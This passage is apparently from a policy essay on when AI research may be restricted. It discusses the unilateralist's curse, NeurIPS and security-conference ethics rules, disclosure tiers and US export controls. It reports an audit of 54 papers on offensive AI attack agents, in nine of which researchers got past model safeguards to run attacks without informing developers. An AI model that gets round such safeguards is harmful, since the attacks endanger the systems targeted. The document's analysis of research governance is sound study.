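| Attackers' average time to find a substitute | 3 months (*λ* = 4) | 13 months (*λ* = 0.95) |
| Chance that a one-year head start works | 11% | 70% |

In the first case, even an unlimited head start would succeed only about 11% of the time. The figures in both columns are illustrative assumptions, but a reviewer could try to estimate the real ones before imposing a delay.

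Commey also points out that a restriction delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. A state agency might steal a model or use a foreign one while a small hospital's security staff wait for permission, in which case the restriction gives the attackers an advantage. It could still be justified, because it also stops opportunists with few skills. When Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions, permanent controlled access came out best in 18.3% of them. That share fell to 7.7% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32.3% with a wider one, so the comparison is more useful for finding out what to measure than for choosing a policy.

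Hagendorff suggests using some of the time and money to prepare society for dangerous applications, in combination with restriction. Restricting one laboratory's paper doesn't stop another laboratory from publishing, but preparation helps no matter who discovers the application.

### The unilateralist's curse

Results also get out despite limits because the least cautious person who has them can release them, whatever the others decide. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides independently whether it would do more good than harm. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly overestimates the benefit.

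Suppose *N* laboratories have the same result, and publishing it would do net harm. Bostrom and colleagues set the true value of the action at −1 and assume that each estimate of it contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The probability *p* that a given laboratory wrongly concludes that publication would do good is then about 16%. The probability that at least one laboratory publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

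| Laboratories with the result | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

None of these laboratories is selfish or unusually reckless. They make honest mistakes, and a single mistake is enough.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people who know about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four laboratories should publish only if it estimates the benefit at 1 or more, rather than at anything above zero. That would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 50% to 9%. If five laboratories followed a majority vote instead, the chance would fall from 58% to 3%.

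The curse weakens the argument for narrow limits because it causes the most mistakes in unclear cases. If a result's true value were −3, the chance that any of ten laboratories acting alone would release it by mistake would be only about 1%. Well-meaning researchers therefore need little help to avoid obvious disasters, and the results they most often misjudge are the mildly harmful ones that narrow limits leave them free to publish. Each of those mistakes does less damage, however, and a rule about clear dangers still helps against people who are careless or don't mean well.

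Giving reviewers a veto creates the opposite problem. If any one of four reviewers can block a paper whose true value is +1, and each has a 16% chance of misjudging it as harmful, they will block half of all such papers. Wartime patent secrecy had this flaw because any one of the four reviewing agencies could impose it.

History also gives some reason to tolerate people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov among many people whose independence did great good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better with more deference, though they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. The essay accepts special caution about weapons technology and says that people who want restraint should argue from specific harms, which is close to what supporters of narrow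 limits ask for.

### Premise 4: vague criteria invite abuse

Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. Google's review of "sensitive topics" showed how a broad category can protect a company's reputation. The research firm RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally lengthened, and that the reason has shifted from safety review to business, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

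People who argue for openness have interests too. In July 2026 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Sacks's own argument was largely about keeping American companies competitive. Nvidia, which sells the hardware that runs open models, published a letter against restricting them, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make either side's argument wrong.

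A more basic objection is that precise criteria don't stop a company from keeping its own secrets, since it never needed a safety reason to do so. "Clear potential for misuse" is also open to interpretation. The premise is most persuasive when someone, such as a government or a conference, restricts other people's work, because the researchers can then demand to know who would misuse it and how. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established procedures and institutions could largely prevent the abuse they fear.

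Such procedures need to distinguish between reasons for secrecy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that would let a laboratory show its evidence for a claim without releasing a dangerous capability. The same levels are also meant to protect trade secrets, so an outsider who sees that a laboratory has withheld its code would need to know whether it did so for safety or for commercial reasons.

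### Premise 5: people are likelier to obey a narrow rule

Researchers give up very little under a narrow rule. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which studies how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, includes its measurements but withholds the templates for producing manipulative content. The researchers argue that manipulators can already buy this kind of help, while defenders need the measurements. The restriction was easy to accept because they could still publish their main findings.

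No one seems to have directly compared how well researchers obey narrow and broad rules. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the American government's unpredictable decisions about access to advanced models have encouraged people to adopt Chinese ones. This suggests that people look for alternatives when they can't predict restrictions, but the report is about customers rather than researchers, and they may also have switched because the Chinese models are much cheaper.

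Biology offers an example of a limit that researchers obeyed. In 1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until scientists had discussed the safety concerns. Bostrom and colleagues note that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. This fits the premise, since the scientists gave up only some of their experiments. But the moratorium also lasted less than a year, and the scientists had agreed to it themselves. Both facts may matter as much as how narrow a rule is.

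Laboratories would also need someone to apply the rule. Wasil and colleagues propose that each leading laboratory set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would skim every paper or planned model release and exempt the obviously harmless ones. They would examine the rest, perhaps within two weeks, and advise the laboratory's leaders to publish, withhold or cut the work. Each laboratory would decide whether the advice was binding.

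Wasil and colleagues expected only 3 to 10 full reviews at the publication rates of the time; OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022. They acknowledge that members might fear retaliation for opposing a release their bosses want. They also propose that researchers answer a questionnaire about catastrophic risks, though some might fill it in as a formality.

Their third proposal deals with rediscovery. A laboratory would put a sensitive paper in a private, time-stamped archive and publish it once another team had released a similar finding or, if it chose, after a set period. The authors would get some credit for being first, and the restriction would end when it had stopped working. This approach suits general findings better than attack tools, because a second version of a dangerous tool might fill in details that the first left out.

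Wasil and colleagues want the boards to consider whether a paper would intensify competition between laboratories, which could count against almost any impressive result. Under narrow limits, a board would have to identify a more direct route to misuse or an accident.

AI systems that produce research could overwhelm boards like these. Tomašev and colleagues warn that more AI-generated research will require more human experts to oversee it, and that people may approve a machine's recommendations too readily. If a laboratory's output grew a hundredfold and the share needing full review stayed the same, 3 to 10 full reviews would become 300 to 1,000.

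Tomašev and colleagues suggest that software could settle the minor cases and leave the difficult ones to people. They also propose controlling access to the AI systems that do sensitive research, which would mean checking users instead of every result. A narrow rule requires full review of fewer papers than a broad rule applied case by case, but an outright ban on a subject requires less review than either. If the backlog of reviews grew too large, a laboratory would have to choose between publishing unchecked work and holding back harmless research.

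### Which premises rest on evidence

Premise 3 is the best measured, at least for models. The gap between open and closed systems is measured in months, but few people have studied whether defenders can act within that time. Good evidence also supports the benefits in premise 1, but deciding whether they outweigh an unprecedented catastrophe requires judging how likely that catastrophe is.

Premise 2 is partly a matter of evidence, since tests can reveal what a finished model does. It also requires judgements about how accurate a prediction must be to justify a limit and how much to prepare now for more dangerous systems. Documented cases support premise 4, but nobody has counted how often safety criteria serve other purposes. Premise 5 is mostly a judgement about how researchers behave, which conferences and laboratories could test by recording how many authors comply with each kind of restriction.

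## Conferences, academic societies and industry associations as setters of criteria

Conferences, academic societies and industry associations could apply one set of criteria to authors from many laboratories and countries, and the people applying the criteria would usually understand the research. The review boards that Wasil and colleagues propose would each cover a single laboratory, and a government's rules mostly apply only within its borders.

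### Why a shared body might do better, and what it lacks

When every organisation writes its own criteria, the rules can work against each other. The Partnership on AI, the coalition that co-hosted the 2019 dinner on publishing, gives several examples of how this could happen. A company delays a release while it looks for ways to reduce the harm, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without protections. A team decides that publishing its training data would be irresponsible, and a conference that requires all data to be public rejects the team's paper. A researcher keeps quiet about a discovery for fear of misuse, and someone else gets the credit.

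A conference could resolve the clash over data by changing its rule. It could also run the kind of time-stamped archive that Wasil and colleagues suggest, so that the cautious researcher keeps the credit. It can do much less about the competitor, who may not care about conferences.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) points out that formal publication leads to jobs, tenure, grants and prestige, which gives conferences and journals a lot of influence over how researchers behave.

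But a conference controls only its own programme. NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, lets authors post preprints of their submissions, so a paper may be public before it is reviewed. According to its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors whose papers are rejected also have two weeks to opt to make them public on OpenReview, the conference's reviewing website. Rejecting a dangerous paper denies its authors prestige and may discourage similar work, but the information can still spread.

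Conferences also have nowhere secure to examine dangerous material. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want the conference to review sensitive evidence, but they acknowledge that it has neither the infrastructure nor the legal agreements to do so. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to keep submissions confidential, which is adequate protection for an unpublished theorem but not for a working attack tool.

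### What researchers said they would accept

At the 2019 dinner, participants reviewed hypothetical breakthroughs in video generation, automated discovery of software flaws, and conversation and reading comprehension. Each case included a paper, code, training data and a trained model. Leibowicz and colleagues report that many participants thought misuse was easier to prevent while designing a project than after finishing it. Several also doubted that a company could keep a large advance secret for long, because news leaks.

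Afterwards, 20 AI researchers answered a short survey. Some thought openness was still the best norm in almost every case, some thought review before publication might be useful, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricts openness at all, everyone should follow the same standards.

In a much larger survey that autumn, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of it. Of the respondents, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that research institutions should review work before publication if it has some chance of doing harm.

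However, the question described review only as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Someone could support that and still object to a committee with the power to block a paper.

Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers must share, and 84% said a high-level description of the methods must be shared "every time", but only 22% said so of the trained model. Academic and industry researchers didn't differ significantly. These answers suggest that a rule limiting the release of model weights would meet less resistance than one limiting papers. Such a rule would suit the narrow-limits position, since weights are usually closer to a usable tool than a description of a method is.

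The respondents also rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

| Organisation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific associations | Above 2.0 |
| Intergovernmental research organisations | Above 2.0 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| US military (rated by those working in the US) | 0.73 |

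This survey is some of the best evidence for having scientific bodies set the criteria, because researchers are more likely to follow criteria from people they trust. But it dates from 2019, when the field's most famous risky release was GPT-2 and the respondents had never seen a model break into a company's network. They may have since become more cautious, or less so if they concluded that the early fears were exaggerated.

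### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* grew out of two years of workshops and consultations after the dinner. It makes two recommendations to each of three groups.

- Individual researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it needed. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
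- Research leaders should review possible harms early in a project, and should praise people who identify them.
- Conferences and journals should judge how well authors have engaged with the consequences of their work. They should also set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

Reporting the computing power used helps a reviewer estimate who could copy the result. A method that needs a week on one graphics card is available to many more criminals than one that needs a data centre.

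The most useful idea is for conferences to give two tasks to different groups. Ordinary reviewers would judge whether authors had thought seriously about misuse, much as they judge whether authors have read earlier work. A separate, multidisciplinary group would examine papers flagged as dangerous and consider redaction, staged release or vetted access to the code before rejecting any of them.

If reviewers relied on the authors' own list of dangers to decide what to reject, they would penalize authors for being honest. Other authors would learn to leave out the worst risks or play down how much their paper contributes. Partnership on AI therefore warns against basing the decision solely on what authors disclose.

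The white paper also recommends matching the amount of discussion to the size of the advance. A paper that slightly improves face recognition could cite an existing account of surveillance risks, while one that makes the technology far cheaper would need to provide its own account. This resembles the test of marginal harm, though a small improvement can occasionally be enough to make an abuse practical. The white paper accepts this and leaves such cases to the separate risk review.

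Partnership on AI's guidance is less helpful on what counts as dangerous. It suggests sorting research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels for laboratories, and lists features that might put work in a higher level. Some of these features would fit narrow limits, such as making an activity vastly easier to carry out on a large scale. Others are much broader, including any radical departure from common machine-learning designs. Partnership on AI says only that such work deserves more scrutiny, but a conference that used the list as a filter would send a lot of harmless theory to its risk reviewers.

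The white paper also suggests exploring an advisory body for AI like the American board that reviewed the bird-flu papers. It notes that each country might need its own, and that the American board's change of mind left its influence uncertain.

In a report written for the same project, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) recommends that publishers keep a record of papers they reject as too risky, with each paper's subfield and the authors' institutions. The record would let outsiders check whether reviewers treat universities and companies alike. Authors would also gradually learn from it which papers are judged too risky, which they cannot learn from a general list of concerns.

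### NeurIPS: from impact statements to ethics review

In 2020 NeurIPS became the main test of these ideas when it required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact. It also asked ethics advisers to review some submissions and rejected four on ethical grounds, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The statements drew early criticism. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute feared that they would become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research if authors wrote them only at the end of a project to avoid rejection. The Partnership on AI, citing a 2020 paper by Abuhamad and Rheault, reports that some researchers felt responsible for the effects of their work but were confused about what to do. It also repeats a call by Prunkl and colleagues for conferences to provide guidance and sample statements.

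Later evidence suggests that the critics had a point. Ashurst and colleagues (2022) analysed the 2020 statements. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, conclude from that analysis that a norm alone doesn't make researchers deal with harm.

NeurIPS introduced a broader checklist in 2021. Authors must still complete a checklist in 2026, but they no longer need a section on broader impacts. They can discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, including the supplementary material. Discussion in the main text now counts towards the nine-page limit, unlike the 2020 statement.

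The 2026 ethics review works as follows:

1. A reviewer, or the area chair who oversees several papers, flags a submission that may violate the conference's Code of Ethics.
2. An ethics review committee comments on it.
3. The authors see the comments and can reply.
4. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account when they assess the paper.
5. In extreme cases, the programme chairs can reject the paper on ethical grounds, however good the science is.

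Ethics reviewers can't reject papers themselves. NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after publication, and its penalties include revoking the paper's publication status and informing the authors' institutions. These powers depend on someone noticing the problem, and a reviewer who specialises in optimisation may know nothing about fraud.

Few of the standards in the NeurIPS code are precise. The ban on research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal is narrow and easy to apply. But the code also prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity", which, taken literally, could cover almost any paper on computer attacks, including papers that help defenders. For most other dangers, authors only have to consider foreseeable harms and report them.

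The rules for releasing artefacts can also conflict. NeurIPS asks authors to put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, for example by making users accept a code of conduct. It also asks that every submission contain enough information to reproduce the results. An author with a dangerous model could satisfy both requirements by describing the method fully and restricting access to the weights, but this wouldn't help if the method itself were dangerous.

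NeurIPS separately directs authors to US State Department guidelines on which institutions may take part, but those guidelines concern foreign policy rather than a paper's content.

### The security conferences' rules for 2026

Computer security researchers regularly publish attacks, so their conferences have more reason than NeurIPS to set clear criteria. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six of the main security conferences. In the table, "conditional" means that a conference encourages a practice without requiring it, or requires it only in certain circumstances.

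| What authors must provide | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | IEEE EuroS&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | ACM AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A titled ethics section | Required | Required | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| An account of who is affected | Required | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| An analysis of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | – |
| Measures to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
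| A discussion of misuse | Conditional | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Details of any ethics-board review | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Disclosure of flaws to those who can fix them | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |

All six reserve the right to reject a paper that doesn't comply. USENIX Security is the strictest, requiring authors to weigh the harms to everyone affected, explain why they decided to go ahead, and either reduce the risks or list the ones that remain. AsiaCCS and EuroS&P give authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

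None of the six conferences requires every author to discuss misuse. They pay more attention to harm done during the research, such as an experiment that disrupts someone else's network. Their rules partly reflect the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. Four of the six refer to it directly or indirectly.

The differences also let authors avoid the strictest rules. A team that doesn't want to explain its decision to release an attack tool can submit the paper to a conference that doesn't require an explanation. The 20 researchers surveyed in 2019 wanted common standards, but standards differ widely even between ACM CCS and AsiaCCS, two conferences run by the same society.

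### An audit of 54 papers on offensive AI agents

Happe and Cito also checked what potentially dangerous papers report. They collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents able to attack computer systems. Companies pay human specialists to do the same work, called penetration testing, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Of the 54 papers, 35 came from a database of published research and 19 were preprints. Happe and Cito excluded papers that only measured what existing models can do.

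These agents are close to the clearest case for restriction under the narrow-limits position. Each is a working tool or the plan for one, and anyone who obtains it could use it against a target whose owner hasn't agreed to a test.

One of the two researchers scored every paper on eleven aspects of ethics reporting. Two language models then scored the papers independently, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

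| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Steps to protect the experiment itself | 91% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the work | 57% |
| Any advice for defenders | 31% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| Withholding or restricting code for security reasons | 7% |

A paper counted as taking a concrete measure if it reported disclosing a flaw to those who could fix it, restricting access to the code for security reasons, or advising defenders specifically about AI attackers. Only eight papers reported any of these. Most of the defensive advice was general, such as keeping systems well configured.

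Authors took far more care over their own laboratories than over the public. Nearly all described precautions such as isolating the agent from other computers or having a person approve its actions, but someone who downloads the code can remove them.

Twenty-one papers (39%) came with source code, and another six included the agents' attack instructions. Twenty-three had no statement on whether the code was available. The researchers may have kept it private for safety, for commercial reasons or because they never tidied it up.

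Of the papers that released code or instructions, 70% acknowledged misuse, compared with 44% of the rest, so a failure to consider the danger doesn't fully explain the releases. Some researchers may have decided the benefit to defenders was worth the risk, but only four of the 54 papers explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and stated a decision.

Peer review made no obvious difference. Preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the published papers, and every paper with code restricted for security reasons was a preprint. With so few papers, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that journals and conferences were already filtering out careless work.

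The audit measures only what authors wrote, and some may have taken precautions without mentioning them. On the most generous assumptions, which count general advice and treat all unreleased code as a safety measure, 70% of papers took some step against misuse. The share of concrete measures is low partly because most papers had no new security flaw to disclose. Only one paper reported such a flaw, and its authors told the vendor. The rest mostly automated attacks that defenders already knew about.

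The researchers did find weaknesses in AI models, however. In nine papers, they got around a model's safeguards to make it carry out attacks, and none of these papers reports telling the company that made the model. Researchers on three papers did warn model developers about dangerous abilities they had observed. Happe and Cito want researchers to treat ways around a model's safeguards like other security flaws, and to give developers time to respond before publishing.

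Most of the 54 papers came out before the 2026 rules, and most would have failed them. Only 37% had a titled ethics section, for instance. Adding one would be easy, and Happe and Cito expect many authors to comply by writing more about possible harms without doing more to prevent them. They want conferences to ask authors what concrete steps prevent the harm and what remaining harm they accept.

To keep limits narrow, a conference could also ask which obstacle the released code removes for an attacker. An agent that repeats well-known attacks on a practice network, less well than free tools do, might need no restriction. An agent that lets an amateur break into a defended company would need at least to be limited to vetted users. Under the current rules, the papers on these two agents could include the same paragraph about dual use.

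### A committee that has to justify secrecy

Two designs from 2026 would give reviewers more definite tasks. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes rules for deciding when safety researchers may withhold part of their evidence. There are four levels of disclosure:

- **L0, public:** the researchers release the code, the tests, the results and whatever data the law allows.
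- **L1, public with redactions:** they remove details that would give readers a dangerous ability, and record why.
- **L2, controlled access:** they share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, who can repeat the work or try to break it.
- **L3, delayed release:** they announce that the material exists and why they are holding it back, then release it once the risk falls or defences are ready.

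Researchers who wanted to restrict something would convene a committee made up of the project's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert in the subject. The committee would complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do
3. whether redaction or controlled access could reduce the danger
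4. which disclosure level applies
5. when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider.

Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. If the restriction is approved, a public log would record its level, the kinds of material withheld, the date or condition for review and the names of those who signed. Anyone could challenge a restriction as too broad, a committee as too close to the researchers, or a delay as too long. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would have had no part in the original decision.

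This comes closer to the narrow-limits position than any of the conference rules. Whoever wants secrecy has to justify it, name the threat and say when the restriction might end. The form would also have exposed Google's "sensitive topics" edits, since nobody could have named an attacker who would be stopped by a more positive paragraph about recommendation systems.

One gap is that lead researchers help judge their own requests. Another is that a company's internal safety team can replace the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, although research claiming to reduce catastrophic risks would still need a named external reviewer. Navaie requires a standing body with recorded minutes for claims that a developer relies on to release a model.

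Researchers would convene the committee only when they wanted to withhold something, so a team that planned to publish a dangerous tool in full wouldn't need to ask anyone. The procedure protects science from unjustified secrecy but does little to protect the public from a careless release. A conference could fill that gap by applying the same five questions to flagged papers.

Nobody has yet shown how well the committee would work. Navaie tested a scoring system for the wider code of practice on eight papers. The raters mostly agreed, but the test didn't involve any decisions about what to withhold.

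### A confidential panel for safety claims

When a company publishes a paper claiming that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, the test questions may be too dangerous to publish. Readers then have to trust the company about one of the most important facts in the paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to accept less public evidence in such cases only if independent experts can see the rest or the authors claim less.

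| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release wouldn't materially raise the risk of harm | Everything needed to repeat the test | Full support for the claim |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for reviewers and a public summary | Strong but qualified support |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | A public explanation of why | Background only, not proof that a model is safe to release |

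In the scheme's first year, authors would state in writing whether their paper makes a safety claim about a frontier model. If it does, they would list each claim, choose a tier, and give the exact model version they tested and the test conditions. Ordinary reviewers would check that the answers made sense. This stage would need no secure facilities and could begin at once.

In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review the controlled material for at most five papers per conference. Members would serve three-year terms and be academics without recent funding from a frontier laboratory, staff of government AI safety institutes, or researchers from independent evaluation organisations. They would have to withdraw from a case if they had co-written a paper with any of the authors in the previous five years.

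An outside host such as a government institute or METR, not the conference, would store any dangerous material on its own secure system, log everyone who opened it and forbid local copies. The conference's senior chairs would choose the host for its expertise, so that authors couldn't pick a lenient one. The panel would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supported the claim, with any reservations.

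In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how much of the evidence outsiders had seen. Authors who gave a weak reason for secrecy would first have to revise it. If they refused to move to a more open tier, the conference would mark down the strength of their claim. It could also reject papers that claimed secrecy in bad faith.

This would deal with the lack of secure handling better than anything NeurIPS does now, but it would be slow and labor-intensive. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper. At that rate, 100 papers would take 4,000 to 6,000 hours. They suggest that a single expert review the less sensitive cases and the full panel review those involving weapons, computer attacks, deception or risks to society as a whole.

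They also want the panel to work without knowing who wrote the paper. That may be impossible for the papers that matter most, because only a few companies build frontier models and the panel could often guess which one the paper came from.

Companies could avoid NeurIPS review by publishing safety claims on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to the conference because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. This is plausible for now, but it means the conference can demand only as much as companies will accept in exchange for that legitimacy.

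The panel would check evidence that researchers had already withheld from a paper, not decide whether a dangerous method should be published. But a risk review would need much the same members, hosts and confidentiality rules, so a conference that built the panel could later ask it to examine attack tools as well.

### Should reviewers have a veto?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that ethics review without the authority to refuse is largely performative. Researchers write impact statements, which let everyone claim to have considered the harm without requiring anyone to stop it. They want institutions to create vetoes for cases such as military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law, and to share the decision with people from the affected communities.

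A simple model illustrates the argument for a veto. It splits responsibility among *n* organisations, and each additional one coordinates with the rest with probability *α*. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then *α*^(*n* − 1)/*n*. With six organisations and *α* at 0.95, that is about 13%. The model assumes that the share is 100% with a veto, so it provides no evidence that real vetoes work.

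Their veto would cover transfer and deployment but not inquiry or publication, so it is poorly suited to conferences, which mostly control publication. It could suit a university deciding whether to license a surveillance tool or sign a contract with a defence company. Its triggers are also broader than clear misuse, because many people regard military research as legitimate.

NeurIPS lets its programme chairs, but not its ethics reviewers, reject a paper. This seems a reasonable compromise, because vetoes by individual reviewers would block many harmless papers. The chairs could improve it by publishing how often they use this power and for what kinds of danger.

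### Industry money and the computing societies

Companies employ many of the people who would write and apply these criteria. A 2021 white paper from Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, acknowledges that many authors and reviewers work in corporate laboratories, that some academics also hold company jobs, and that outsiders struggle to tell a real safety concern from an attempt to protect intellectual property.

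The white paper suggests that authors disclose their funding and any edits their employer made. NeurIPS now requires accepted papers to list financial support for the work and other relevant financial ties from the previous 36 months. This statement doesn't cover employers' edits, so Google's researchers could have completed it truthfully without mentioning that a manager had told them to sound more positive.

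Partnership on AI has also proposed a pool of experts, including security specialists, social scientists and people from affected communities, to advise on difficult publication decisions. The experts would sign non-disclosure agreements to reassure companies that rivals wouldn't learn about their work. Those agreements would need an exception, like the one METR had with Anthropic, so that experts could still report when a "safety" restriction was really commercial.

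A purely industrial body has a stronger conflict of interest. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This form of managed access can quickly warn the companies best placed to act. But the agreement covers what members tell each other and gives a university researcher no test for deciding what to publish. If the forum wrote such a test, its members could gain from one that kept research away from smaller rivals.

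Partnership on AI notes that a company can also gain market power through openness, by releasing free software that everyone else builds on. Such a company would prefer weak criteria. Expensive review can distort competition too, because start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford a review department.

Academic societies have less direct commercial interest, but they have mostly made rules about procedure. In 2018 the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), proposed that peer reviewers consider the negative effects of computing research, and Partnership on AI later built on that idea. The ACM also awards badges to papers whose code or data reviewers have examined, and authors can show proprietary material to the reviewers without releasing it. A badge shows that someone has checked the code, but does not indicate whether publishing it was wise.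 Vishwarupe and colleagues modelled their labels on these badges.

Companies still have to be involved, because they know what their unreleased models can do and which attacks they have seen. Vishwarupe and colleagues sensibly propose that industry researchers could advise their panel when nobody else had the expertise, but could not vote, and that the panel would have to record their advice in its public statement.

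## Government limits: classification, export rules and foreign collaboration

A government can make sharing AI research a crime. It can classify the work, require a licence to share it with foreigners, or forbid dealings with particular institutions. Confining limits to research with clear potential for misuse or accident would still allow such rules for that research, but many existing rules depend mainly on who would receive it.

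### The Corson report's grey area

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology through open contact with American scientists. A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the problem in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report. The panel found that a lot of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but very little of it came from universities or open science.

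The panel wanted most university research to be completely open and some of it classified. Between the two it saw a small "gray area" where milder limits made sense. It recommended no restriction of any kind on university research unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
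3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

Even then, if the work didn't need to be classified, the panel would have allowed only two restrictions. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from working directly on a project it funded, though not from the university's buildings or classes. It could also ask to receive a manuscript at the same time as the publisher and would have 60 days to request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to regularly count these restrictions.

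The panel opposed using export rules for this grey area. It complained that the official list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages and that part of it was secret, so some people who had to follow the list couldn't read all of it.

Much of today's AI research would meet the criterion about speed, and some would meet the one about military use, but most would fail the last criterion because Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best American ones. The panel was in effect asking about marginal harm, four decades before Kapoor and colleagues applied the idea to open models.

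But the panel had a rival state in mind, and its criteria don't cover criminals or accidents. A voice-cloning tool that helps fraudsters but not an army would go unrestricted. The criteria also allow a limit only when the research is dangerous and the recipient's identity is a concern.

### NSDD-189 and the fundamental research exclusion

President Reagan made openness the general rule in September 1985 by signing National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It contrasts such work with proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies or governments usually restrict.

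A White House (1985) directive said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government would classify the work. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned at the time that a careful reading revealed a loophole. This may be the directive's exception for restrictions under other laws, which include the export-control laws.

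Those export rules now contain a fundamental research exclusion based on the directive. According to Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, it covers technical information and software if the researchers are doing fundamental research, intend to publish the results, and have accepted no limits on publication or on who may take part. A project can therefore lose the exclusion if its sponsor demands the right to approve the paper or to keep Chinese citizens off the team.

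The exclusion depends on whether the researchers intend to publish, regardless of how dangerous the research is or who receives it. It can cover a method for breaking into hospital networks that a university team intends to publish, but not a company's secret method for improving a spelling checker.

US export rules give careful researchers an awkward incentive to publish their results rather than restrict them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs most export controls, explains that results can come under its rules once a researcher decides to keep them restricted. The researcher doesn't always need a licence to share them. But an American team that withheld dangerous code and wanted to deposit it with a body abroad, such as IBBIS in Geneva, would have to check whether it needed one, though it could publish the same code openly without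 checking.

### One AI project under the export rules

Suppose a team at a Californian university builds an AI agent that finds and exploits software flaws. The team writes a paper and publishes the agent's weights, but keeps secret its notes on how to train the agent. One of its doctoral students is a Chinese citizen.

| What the team shares | Treatment under US export rules | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
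| The paper | No licence | Publication |
| The open weights | Generally no licence | Publication |
| The secret notes, emailed to a colleague abroad | May need a licence | Subject, destination, recipient and use |
| The same notes, shown to the Chinese student in California | May need a licence, as an export to China | The same, with citizenship as the destination |

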